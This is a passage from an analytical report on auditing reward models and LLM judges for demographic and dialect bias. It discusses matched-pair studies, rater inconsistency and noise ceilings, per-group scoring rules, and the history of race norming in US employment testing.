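| Hispanic; white | 73% | +7.3 | −9.2 |
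| Black; Hispanic | 82% | −1.7 | −1.9 |

The win rates are a poor measure of the size of the bias. When two comments are identical except for the added sentence, a consistent bonus of just 0.01 reward points would win every time. The changes in accuracy are a better guide. The model favored "I am black" over "I am hispanic" in 82% of otherwise identical pairs, but accuracy hardly changed depending on which sentence was added to the better comment. With "woman" and "man," accuracy was 85% in one arrangement and 70% in the other. On a human resources forum, adding "man" to the better comment and "woman" to the worse one lowered accuracy to 47%, slightly below chance.

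The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit comments favored "woman" over "man," and usually "black" over "hispanic" over "white." Models trained on Anthropic's collection of choices between AI responses mostly favored the version with no added sentence, and tended to favor "white" over "black." Kumar and colleagues also tested the language models before this training and found different biases. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favored "white" over "hispanic," and Falcon-7B did the opposite. Training on Reddit comments made the models' biases much more alike, which is good evidence that most of the bias came from the preference data.

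The added sentence is somewhat relevant to quality. A chatbot that writes "I am a woman" is saying something false, and a Reddit comment that begins this way may seem more personal. Comparing the "woman" and "man" versions avoids most of this problem, but comparing either one with the text without the added sentence does not.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely write like this, but they defend the sentences as a diagnostic tool because a deployed system could get similar information from a user's profile or from earlier in a conversation. However, a profile describes the person asking, while the sentence in this experiment describes whoever wrote the response. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a reward model would treat a woman's question differently from a man's.

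### The same answers in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. These are their names for what this report calls African American English and Standard American English. They started with RewardBench, a widely used test set in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, and removed the examples that contained computer code, which left 1,843.

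They then translated the prompts and responses into African American English with two sets of ten rules. The first set changes grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The second changes spelling to reflect pronunciation.

All 17 models ranked the translated responses less accurately. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, averaged 4, and was significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model favored the refusal in Standard American English but favored the response that gave out the PIN in the translation. Part of the reason may be that the training data contains little African American English. A dialect classifier gave the public data sets used to train these models average scores of 0.05 to 0.08 for African American English, compared with 0.39 for texts that people had written in the dialect.

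Accuracy at ranking responses in African American English doesn't show whether a model penalizes the dialect, because taking two points off every such response would leave their order unchanged. Mire and colleagues therefore compared the reward for each response with the reward for its translation. Every model scored the Standard American versions higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. If these are standard deviations of the paired differences, and the differences follow a normal distribution, the Standard American version scored higher in about 67% to 85% of pairs.

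The prompt's dialect made little difference to the preference for Standard American responses. By my calculation from Mire and colleagues' figures, that preference averaged 0.62 standard deviations when the prompt was also in Standard American English and 0.57 when it was in African American English. They object that such rewards steer conversations away from the user's dialect. But they also cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used Standard American English. A reward model could therefore predict these users' choices well and still fail measurement invariance.

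### Did translation make the answers worse?

Three speakers of African American English had checked the translation rules for grammar on more than 2,500 sentence pairs, and a majority judged each rule correct at least 91% of the time. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated social media posts translated with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

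The translations mostly keep the meaning but can read oddly. For example, one translated response asks the user to "uploat" some test results. A careful reader might give that response a lower score because the word looks like a typo, without being biased against the dialect. A long response gives the translation rules many chances to produce such words.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, checked similar pairs with a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. On a scale where identical texts score 1, rule-based translations scored at least 0.98 against the originals, and unrelated texts averaged 0.41. This supports the claim that translation keeps the meaning, but not that it keeps the quality. Tweets in Yang's collection still scored 0.956 against the originals after their letters were randomly swapped, higher than the 0.92 between tweets in African American English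 and people's rewrites of them.

Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in African American English with rewrites in Standard American English. On these pairs, the models no longer consistently preferred one dialect. Six models scored the Standard American English versions higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher, and two showed no significant difference.

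Five of the 17 models are chatbots trained by direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. Their reward for a text depends on how much this training raised the text's probability. The three models with the strongest preferences for African American English were among these five. Of the other 12, five favored African American English, five favored the other dialect, and two favored neither.

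Mire and colleagues put more weight on the RewardBench results because tweets are unlike chatbot responses and had no prompts. That concern is reasonable, but a tendency to score translated text lower might also explain part of the difference. The translations were in African American English in the first test and in Standard American English in the second, so this tendency would push the results in opposite directions. It can't be the whole explanation, since six models favored the human rewrites.

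To help separate these possibilities, an auditor could add an equal number of ordinary misspellings to the Standard American responses and see whether the rewards fell as much. Better still, people who speak both dialects could write the same answers in each.

Newer evidence also suggests that reward models don't always penalize dialects. Yang found that they scored words and word fragments unique to African American English higher than those unique to Standard American English. In full reasoning problems, they did penalize dialects, but the size of the penalty varied by task and model. The drop in accuracy is more consistent, but it comes entirely from machine-translated text.

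### Judges that see both versions

LLM judges may show more dialect bias when they compare texts side by side than when they rate them one at a time. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three language models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. Each pair expressed the same intent in African American English and Standard American English. The models rated the African American English tweets more negatively. The difference was larger when the models saw both versions together, and also when the instructions named the dialects.

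Developers often have judges compare two responses directly, so this is a reason to test them that way. But as with the sentences about identity, two versions of the same tweet give the model little to compare except the dialect, so the effect may be weaker when one response is clearly more useful. The models also rated traits, such as sophistication, that a judge of chatbot responses might not consider.

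### Matched images

Developers of image generators also use reward models to estimate how much people will like an image or how well it fits the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on sets of images that differed mainly in the apparent race or gender of the person shown.

HPS and ImageReward, both trained on people's preferences, generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described the person as "dishonest." VQAScore, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. When prompts named occupations, the models tended to score men's faces higher for jobs that mostly men do and women's faces higher for jobs that mostly women do.

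Images are harder to match than text. The pairs sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background. The researchers acknowledge that the pairs are not strict counterfactuals, but argue that perfectly matched images don't exist for a characteristic like race. Even so, these differences would have to correlate with race across several collections to produce such consistent rankings.

They also tested what happens when a developer uses the reward to improve images. They started with images of Asian, Black and Latino people, generated so that the prompt (for example, "photo of a doctor working in a hospital") didn't need to mention race. A program then raised the reward by repeatedly adjusting the random noise from which the generator makes an image. Afterward, a classifier labeled the person's apparent race.

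Averaged over the three groups, 89% of the images became images of White people when HPS was the reward, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP, a model that measures how well images match text. Some change would happen with any reward. The baseline reward, a formula based only on fine detail in the image, with no training data, gives 20% when averaged the same way. Two other reward models, PickScore and Aesthetic, were close to that baseline at 21% and 20%, so not all the reward models pulled images toward White faces.

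Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The classifier might have exaggerated some of the changes because it relies on CLIP, which is also one of the reward models and the basis of HPS and PickScore. Some changes are visible in the published examples, though. The experiment also measures how using reward models changes the output, which the text audits do not. Kumar and colleagues and Mire and colleagues did not train language models with the reward models they tested, so we don't know how much the differences they found would affect a finished chatbot.

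### Answers that GPT-4o imitated

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied the answers. They asked GPT-4o to imagine being a member of a given group and answer questions on 710 controversial topics, such as whether to legalize internet gambling, in at most 50 words each. Reward models then scored the answers.

In the highlighted results, imitated non-religious answers had an average reward of −6.33, compared with −7.08 for Muslim answers and −7.23 for Buddhist ones. Women's answers averaged −5.47, men's −5.57 and non-binary people's −6.02. The gap of 0.9 between non-religious and Buddhist answers is large enough that the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 71% chance that people prefer the higher-scored answer.

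But GPT-4o wrote all of these answers, so they may reflect its stereotypes more than the groups' actual views. If told to imagine being Buddhist, it might oppose gambling by appealing to Buddhist teachings. If the imagined person is non-religious, it might weigh personal freedom against the risk of addiction, as chatbots often do. Many real Buddhists might give the second answer and never mention their religion. In that case, the reward model would be penalizing GPT-4o's stereotype of Buddhists rather than their actual views.

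The instructions themselves may have affected the scores. Even the non-religious answers scored about 0.8 points lower on average than the men's and women's answers to the same questions. Perhaps any mention of religion in the instructions led GPT-4o to write answers that the reward model scored lower.

The method covers even groups with only a handful of members in PRISM, and its common questions and word limit make the answers easier to compare than texts people wrote for different purposes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of synthetic answers may not reflect real interactions or conflicts of values. They could strengthen the test by asking members of each group which imitated answers they would endorse, and scoring only those.

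The results by location don't fully match those from CIVICS, a collection of real civic statements that Li and colleagues also scored. In CIVICS, statements from Australia and Canada had the lowest average rewards (0.65 and 0.70) and statements from Italy had the highest (2.24), whereas imitated North American answers scored near the top. The CIVICS statements came from different institutions and made different points, so they are a weak check on the results by location.

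### Different texts for every group

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) treated eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science, as occupational groups. They called a reward model fair if its average reward was about the same for each group. They collected 2,000 titles and abstracts per field from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the paper's actual abstract, so both the prompts and the responses differed between groups.

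All eight reward models tested gave significantly different rewards across fields. I estimate from the published test statistics that field explained 3% to 18% of the variance in rewards, depending on the model.

Song and colleagues defend this design by arguing that real groups ask different questions and rarely state their identity. Tests that change only one word in a prompt can't detect a model that handles economists' questions worse than physicists'. Expert-written text also avoids the problem with GPT-4o's imitations. Their definition of fairness is sound in principle too, because it requires each group's texts to be equally good.

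Song and colleagues argue that expert authorship guarantees high quality, but that doesn't show that the abstracts are equally good in every field. The abstracts also differ in length and style, and some titles give more information about the paper than others. A difference in average scores could therefore come from the texts or from the model.

Rewards for different prompts also have no common zero point, so a higher average reward for physics doesn't show that the model favors physicists.

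This also undermines the finding that better reward models are fairer. Song and colleagues divided the largest gap between fields by the average reward, and the two models with the best overall performance had the smallest percentages, 12% and 10%. But if two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the overall average, and adding 10 points to every score reduces that percentage to 9% without changing the gap. Adding points to every score doesn't affect their significance test, and by that measure the top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had the second-largest differences of the eight.

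Differences in average reward between prompts can still matter, for example when a developer builds a training set by keeping every response above a fixed reward. Fields with lower average rewards will then lose more of their texts, whether or not those texts are worse.

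## When is low agreement a fault of the data rather than the model?

A reward model can match only 70% of a group's choices and still have learned the group's preferences as well as any single ranking could. People contradict their own earlier choices, and members of a group disagree with one another. Both lower the agreement rate of even the best model that uses one ranking for the whole group. But low agreement can also mean that the model has the group's shared preferences wrong, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

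### Three groups with the same agreement rate

Suppose a reward model agrees with 70% of the choices made by each of three groups. In the inconsistent group, everyone prefers the same response in each pair but picks the other one 30% of the time. In the divided group, 70% of members always pick one response in each pair and 30% always pick the other. For both groups, the model always ranks the more popular response first. In the misjudged group, everyone always picks the same response, but the model ranks it first in only 70% of pairs.

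| Group | Same person, asked twice | Two members, same pair | Model and a member | Best possible ranking and a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 58% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Divided | 100% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Misjudged | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

A better shared ranking would help only the misjudged group. To identify that group, an auditor needs several members' choices on the same pairs. Those choices can't distinguish the inconsistent group from the divided one, because two members of either group agree 58% of the time. To tell those two groups apart, the auditor has to ask some people the same question twice.

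Nobody observes the preferences in the last column directly, but held-out people can help estimate them. The auditor splits the group in half, ranks each pair of responses by the majority vote of one half, and counts how often that ranking matches the other half's choices. If the votes match 85% of the choices and the model matches 70%, the model is missing something that members share. With few voters, the vote will sometimes favor the response that is less popular in the group, so the best possible ranking would match even more of the choices.

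Members of a group always disagree to some degree, and Xu and Jurgens warn that a person's group does not reliably predict their answers. Suppose that on every pair, 90% of one group and 75% of another prefer the same response. A model that ranks that response first will show a 15-point gap in agreement even though it matches the majority in both groups. The second group is still served less well, because a quarter of its members get the response they like less, compared with a tenth of the first group.

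Mistaking a divided group for an inconsistent one can make things worse for the minority. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a training method that estimates each rater's reliability and infers a single true preference behind the raters' answers. The paper lists cultural background as one cause of differences in reliability. Such a method could treat the 30% in the divided group as unreliable, although they never contradict themselves.

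Few data sets allow the full comparison. Several have more than one person's choice on each pair, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in which at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Repeat judgments by the same person are much rarer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) found 44 cases in which the same participant rated an identical response more than once, and 40 in which different participants rated an identical response. Scores varied more between people than within them, which suggests some stable disagreement, but there are far too few cases to compare groups.

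*Consistency is Key* (2023) tried to explain why raters disagree about particular texts by measuring how often they agreed with themselves and with one another. Sixteen crowd workers labeled 50 disputed texts in each of four tasks, such as detecting offensive language, and repeated the work two weeks later. They matched their own earlier labels 74% of the time and one another's 67% of the time. But when researchers separately sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, the categories didn't correspond to the agreement rates. The researchers had also struggled to agree on the categories. Repeated labeling can therefore show how much of a group's disagreement is inconsistency, but a few answers won't explain why people disagree about a single text.

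### Correcting for inconsistency

Suppose a model ranks pairs as a person truly prefers them at rate *a*, and the person gives the opposite answer at rate *e*. The model matches the recorded answer when the model is right and the person doesn't flip, or when the model is wrong and the person does:

observed agreement = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If *a* is 0.8, a flip rate of 0.1 gives an agreement rate of 74% and a flip rate of 0.2 gives 68%. An audit of two groups with these flip rates would show a 6-point gap, although the model predicts their true preferences equally well. A perfect model would agree with 90% of the first group's answers and 80% of the second's, which are the groups' noise ceilings.

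Repeated answers provide an estimate of *e*. A person gives the same answer twice by flipping neither time or both times, so

self-agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)

If people repeat 68% of their choices, *e*(1 − *e*) is 0.16 and *e* is 0.2. Solving the earlier equation for *a* then gives

*a* = (observed agreement − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

For an observed agreement of 68%, this is 0.48 / 0.6, or 0.8. The calculation is a version of the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 correction, which divides a correlation by the square root of the reliability.

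*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has such data. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, where one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer 68% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 20% if one ignores ties. They repeated 74% of their choices when they had first rated one answer "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better," which implies flip rates of about 15% and 29%.

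The researchers tested their models only on pairs in which one option had been rated "much better". An LLM judge agreed with 59.6% of these choices, and a reward model designed for the task agreed with 72.8%. With a flip rate of 15%, even a perfect model would agree with only about 85%. Correcting for this raises the judge's agreement to 64% and the reward model's to 83%, so inconsistency explains only a little of the judge's low agreement.

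However, 75 repeats give only a rough estimate of the flip rate. Its 95% confidence interval would run from 12% to 31% even if the repeats were independent. A model with an observed agreement of 68% could then have a true accuracy from 74% to 97%. With 1,000 independent repeats, the range for true accuracy would narrow to between 78% and 83%, but an auditor would need 1,000 from each group.

The correction also assumes that people are equally likely to reverse their choice on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard account of choice behind the Bradley-Terry formula, in which how much a person likes each response varies randomly from one occasion to the next. People therefore reverse their choice more often when they like the two responses about equally, and models probably make more mistakes on those pairs too.

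Suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard. The model is right on 95% of the easy pairs, which have a flip rate of 5%, and on 65% of the hard pairs, which have a flip rate of 35%. Its true accuracy is 80%, but applying the correction to all pairs together gives 84%. Applying it separately to easy and hard pairs gives the right accuracy for each.

Two more assumptions are easier to check. People's second answers must not depend on remembering their first, so the auditor should wait long enough for them to forget, but not so long that they change their minds. The model must give the same ranking every time. An ordinary reward model does, but an LLM judge may not. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two LLM judges compare the same responses repeatedly on 29 questions. Both were almost perfectly consistent on many questions, but each had a flip rate above 20% on eight.

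Inconsistency can also flatten a group's regression line, as it did for the group in an earlier section that chose at random 40% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for some inconsistency, so the slope falls only when a group is less consistent than the formula predicts. At a reward margin of 2, a person who followed the formula exactly would repeat only 79% of her choices.

Demographic groups may not differ much in how consistent they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts were. Demographic traits, ideology and psychological measures explained little or none of the differences in consistency. That makes inconsistency a less likely explanation for large gaps between demographic groups. However, 100 people are too few to rule out small differences, and judging harm is a different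 task from choosing between responses.

### Ceilings based on several raters

A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between raters as the ceiling when nobody has answered twice. Two people with the same preferences and flip rates of 20% agree with each other 68% of the time, while a perfect model agrees with each of them 80% of the time. The people who labeled data for OpenAI agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (see the first section). If flips caused all of their disagreement, a perfect model could match about 84% of their choices.

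Averaging several ratings removes some of the noise and raises the ceiling on how closely a model's predictions can correlate with the ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a classifier that predicts how safe a place looks to people. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the expected ceiling for any model was 0.74, and the classifier reached 0.26. By the same formula, two ratings per image would lower the ceiling to 0.49. A model could therefore seem to predict a group's opinions less well only because the group supplied fewer raters.

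Pooled ratings can also make a judge look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed three tests of LLM judges on software tasks. In one, nine students rated how readable pieces of code were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.23 among the students and 0.28 between the judge and the students' median rating. But the median is less noisy than any one student's ratings. Comparing each student with the median of the other eight raised agreement to 0.40, above the judge's 0.28.

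Testing a judge on the items that people dispute most also makes it look misleadingly good compared with human raters. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while the human raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and selected the disputed summaries using only the other raters' disagreement. That human appeared to outperform the other raters by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had. The raters' random errors help put items in the disputed set, which artificially lowers their agreement there, while an outsider's ratings don't affect the selection. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, showed no consistent improvement over the older judges.

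Auditors should make the same kind of matched comparison when they compare groups. If a judge agrees less with one group's pooled ratings, the auditor can check how well a member of that group agrees with the pooled ratings of the other members. If members agree with those ratings much more than the judge does, disagreement within the group can't fully explain the judge's low agreement.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) showed that ceilings based on three or four raters depend heavily on the method. If people split 80% to 20% on the emotion in every text, three raters will be unanimous on 52% of the texts. A simple estimate counts those texts as undisputed, so on average it puts the unavoidable error at 16% instead of 20%.

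Inoshita corrected for this in several ways, and also estimated the ceiling from one set of raters and tested the classifier on another, so that the same people's quirks wouldn't affect both. For one emotion classifier, the estimated share of errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A share above 100% is impossible, so some of the corrections were too large. Inoshita claimed only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable, and this also depends on separating careless labels from real ambiguity.

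In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses from language models, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. Ratings this consistent contain little noise, so if a judge disagrees with them, the fault is almost certainly in the judge.

### Would more data from a group close its gap?

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides a group's prediction error into three parts. Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible model. Bias is the model's consistent error, and variance is error that depends on which examples were in the training data. More training examples mainly reduce variance. If one group has more noise, no model can have equal error rates for both groups unless it gets additional information or predicts the less noisy group's answers worse than it could.

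Adding data from one group to a shared reward model's training set also gives that group more weight. This can move the model's ranking toward the group's preferences and away from those of people who disagree. The extra data won't make inconsistent people more consistent or settle disagreements within the group.

The broadest evidence on this question concerns individuals. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 data sets of people's ratings of texts, such as how polite or offensive they were. Most of the algorithms learned to predict each person's ratings from that person's other ratings and everyone else's. The researchers then asked whose ratings the algorithms predicted badly.

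Prediction errors were higher for people who disagreed more with others, by 0.025 of the squared rating range for each standard deviation of disagreement. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error of 25 points to about 30. The amount of data a person had supplied made no significant difference (0.001 per standard deviation, with a confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.003).

This is evidence against the idea that algorithms predict unusual people badly only because they have too few ratings from those people. But the study can't show why disagreement goes with higher error. People who answer at random and people with stable minority opinions will both disagree with most others. No algorithm can predict the random answers, but one could in principle learn the minority opinions.

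The result about data is also weaker than the narrow interval suggests. Lowmanstone and colleagues measured the share of a data set's texts that each person had not rated. With 10,000 texts, the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 ratings is 22 times as large on this measure as the difference between 5 and 50, even though extra data should help more between 5 and 50. They also controlled for the logarithm of the number of ratings each person had in the test set. People with more test ratings usually have more training ratings too, so this control could absorb much of the effect they were looking for.

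Even a perfect version of the study wouldn't settle the question for groups, because the study didn't test what happens when researchers recruit more people like those the algorithms predict badly. Ratings from 50 more Hindu participants could show which preferences they share, while 50 more ratings from one Hindu participant would only show that person's taste. If the gap exists because the model misses preferences the group shares, ratings from new members could help a lot. An auditor should look for evidence of such preferences before promising that more data will close the gap.

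### When ratings don't reflect what people want

All these corrections treat a group's consistent answers as the target, but consistent answers can also mislead, partly because groups use rating scales differently. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) studied how closely language models' answers match those of people in Europe, and included an imaginary model that always chose the middle of the scale. Its answers expressed no opinions, but they appeared closer to some groups' answers than to others' because some groups choose extreme answers more often.

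*PRISM-X* (2026) describes how PRISM participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the scores. Turning these ratings into choices between responses removes differences in generosity, but people who give several responses the top score still produce more ties. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) used another common adjustment, which subtracts each person's average rating and divides by the spread of that person's ratings. This removes real differences along with rating habits, so if one group dislikes every response, its adjusted ratings won't show it.

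Raters may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater could still answer consistently, so repeating questions wouldn't reveal the difference. If a whole group reads the word differently, auditors could mistake a problem with the instructions for a difference in preferences. Interviewing raters, or asking them about information and support separately, would help distinguish the two.

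Raters working in a second language are a harder case. Someone who misses a subtle error might choose inconsistently, which repeated questions would detect. But she might also consistently choose the answer with shorter sentences. That is a real preference about English answers, and a reward model should predict it if she will use the system in English, but it is weak evidence of what she would choose in her first language. An auditor could measure the difference by having bilingual people judge the same pairs in both languages. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having professional translators prepare their survey in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

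Zhang and colleagues' survey also shows that the available responses can leave out what people want. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday prompts. Three responses represented different values, such as traditional, secular and balanced ones, and the fourth was an ordinary chatbot answer. They then collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned toward secular values and personal autonomy, and covered only 41% of people's preference scores. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one.

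The 41% may be too low, because the main analysis left out every case where someone chose the ordinary chatbot answer, which would have given less weight to people who liked the usual style. But the lack of traditional answers doesn't depend on whether those cases are included.

In one example, a grieving person wants an answer that affirms her faith. If both responses are secular, her choice shows only which one she dislikes less. A reward model might predict that choice correctly and still give a low score to the answer she wants. Or she might choose almost at random, and the audit would show low agreement for a reason unrelated to the model. Repeating the comparison could detect that randomness, but learning her preference would require different responses. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer to 60%.

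### How much authority a stated preference has

A college grade is a professor's judgment of how well a student did, and the professor can be wrong. If a test score disagrees with the grade, researchers can look for other evidence of what the student learned. But when someone says which of two answers she would rather receive, she is speaking for herself, and an auditor will rarely have better evidence of her preference. If a reward model predicts the opposite, the model is wrong. Stated preferences are therefore a better criterion for rater groups than grades are for students.

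A rater is the authority on what she wants, but she can be wrong about the quality of a text. An inaccurate medical answer is still inaccurate if she chooses it, so an audit that compares groups of texts can't determine their quality by counting raters' choices.

A rater's answer also carries less weight if she had no preference before someone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They suggest checking whether preferences stay the same over time, hold across different wordings, and predict what people do. Their PRISM figures make it hard to tell how common such swings are. They report that only 20% of very similar pairs differed by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with the average difference of 23.7 points they report over all the pairs.

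Discarding inconsistent raters is risky because it could remove the views of people who see less harm. In the harm ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary, so harsh raters may look consistent partly because the scale ends at 100.

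People can also regret choices they made sincerely and consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a health assistant trained on ratings could learn to comfort patients in the moment instead of helping them over time. A patient who picks the reassuring answer today may wish next month that she had received the blunt one. Both preferences are hers, so to find out which answer served her better, an auditor has to ask her again after she has lived with the advice.

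## Should each group get its own scoring rule?

When two groups' regression lines differ, using a separate line for each group gives the most accurate predictions, provided there is enough data to estimate both. US law has barred employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex since 1991. Most of the reasons for that ban don't apply to a chatbot meant to give people answers they like. But a person's past choices are usually a better guide to what they like than their group's average.

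### How much data a separate line needs

Suppose a college knows its common line well and wants to estimate the gap between it and one group's line. Grades scatter around the group's line with a standard deviation of 0.6, so an estimate from *n* students has a variance of 0.36/*n*. If the true gap is *d*, ignoring it adds *d*² to the group's average squared error, while correcting for the estimated gap adds 0.36/*n*. The correction helps, on average, once *n* exceeds 0.36/*d*².

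Ten students are enough when the gap is 0.19 grade points, like the one between Black and white students in the College Board's data. The college would need 225 students for a gap of 0.04, like the one that random error produced between city and rural students. Estimating a separate slope as well takes more data. This helps explain why Sawyer found that equations allowing for race or ethnicity made predictions for new students worse more often than better.

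### Partial pooling

A developer can also compromise between one rule for everyone and a separate rule for each group. Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

pooled estimate = *w* × group's own estimate + (1 − *w*) × average of all groups

*w* = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance of the group's own estimate)

Suppose the group from earlier sections that liked long answers judged 50 pairs in which both responses had the same reward, and chose the longer one 34 times. The log-odds are ln(34/16), or 0.75, with a variance of about 1/34 + 1/16, or 0.09. Suppose also that the true log-odds average 0 across many groups and have a variance of 0.09. Then *w* is 0.5 and the pooled estimate is 0.38, which corresponds to choosing the longer response 59% of the time instead of the observed 68%. If the group had chosen the longer response in 340 of 500 pairs, *w* would be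 0.91 and the pooled estimate would correspond to 66%.

With 50 choices per group, partial pooling would have about half the average squared error of either alternative. Partial pooling can also change which response ranks first. If the shorter response's reward is 0.5 points higher before any length bonus, a bonus of 0.75 puts the longer response first, but a bonus of 0.38 does not. But a small group whose tastes really are unusual gets a rule too close to everyone else's until it supplies more data.

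### Score adjustment in employment testing

During the 1980s, the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, used a different kind of group rule. It converted scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery into percentiles within each applicant's own racial or ethnic group, a practice that became known as race norming.

The conversion greatly changed who was referred. If one group averages a standard deviation lower than another, a cutoff that admits 10% of the higher-scoring group admits only about 1% of the lower-scoring one. At that cutoff, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations is enough to violate the 80% guideline for adverse impact.

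Using percentiles within groups can adjust scores in the opposite direction from using separate regression lines. In the earlier example of a fair but imperfect test, city students averaged 70 and rural students 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A rural student who scored 65 was at the 69th percentile of the rural group, level with a city student who scored 75, so matching percentiles adds 10 points to the rural student's score. But the separate regression lines gave that rural student an expected grade of 2.28, the same as a city student who scored 62.5, so matching expected grades subtracts 2.5 points.

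*Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a set of course notes, lists two reasons for adjusting scores, a social one (reaching goals such as a diverse workforce) and a technical one (correcting for groups' different regression lines). Hiring tests have mostly overpredicted Black workers' performance, so the technical correction would usually have lowered their scores.

A better argument for race norming than the technical one was that even a fair test rejects a larger share of the suitable applicants from a lower-scoring group, as Borsboom and colleagues later proved. Ranking applicants by percentile within their own group offsets this and still selects the highest scorers in each group. Thorndike had already accepted separate regression lines and cutoffs as a way to select fairly. In 1989 a committee of the National Academies recommended that the Employment Service's system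 continue to use score adjustments, for technical and social reasons.

Opponents objected that two applicants with the same score would be treated differently because of their race. The employer would also pass over some people with higher expected performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the psychologist Robert Guion, who wrote in 1966 that unfair discrimination occurs when people with equal chances of success on the job have unequal chances of being hired. Race norming violates that definition, but ignoring group membership can also violate it when the regression lines differ. In the example, the rural student with 65 and the city student with 62.5 have the same expected grade, but a college that uses raw scores would rank the rural student higher.

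Congress ended the practice with section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Employers selecting candidates and agencies referring them may not adjust scores on an employment test, set different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" because of sex, race, color, national origin or religion. The section makes no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy. If a test underpredicted women's job performance by a known amount, an employer could redesign the test but apparently could not add the missing points to women's scores.

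### Disparate impact rules in late 2026

Section 106 bars employers from adjusting scores to remove gaps between groups, but another part of US law gives them a reason to narrow those gaps. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court adopted in 1971 and Congress wrote into the statute in 1991, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that excludes more of one group than another. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but can still lose if it refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

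New Haven, Connecticut, faced a conflict between these rules when white firefighters outscored others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that throwing them out was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the 1978 federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argued that they push employers toward decisions based on race, and that the doctrine should cover only practices that suggest intentional discrimination. The office would presume that aptitude tests are job-related, so employers would rarely have to prove that a test predicts performance. The guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation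 for studies that try to prove this, including any corrections for unreliability and range restriction.

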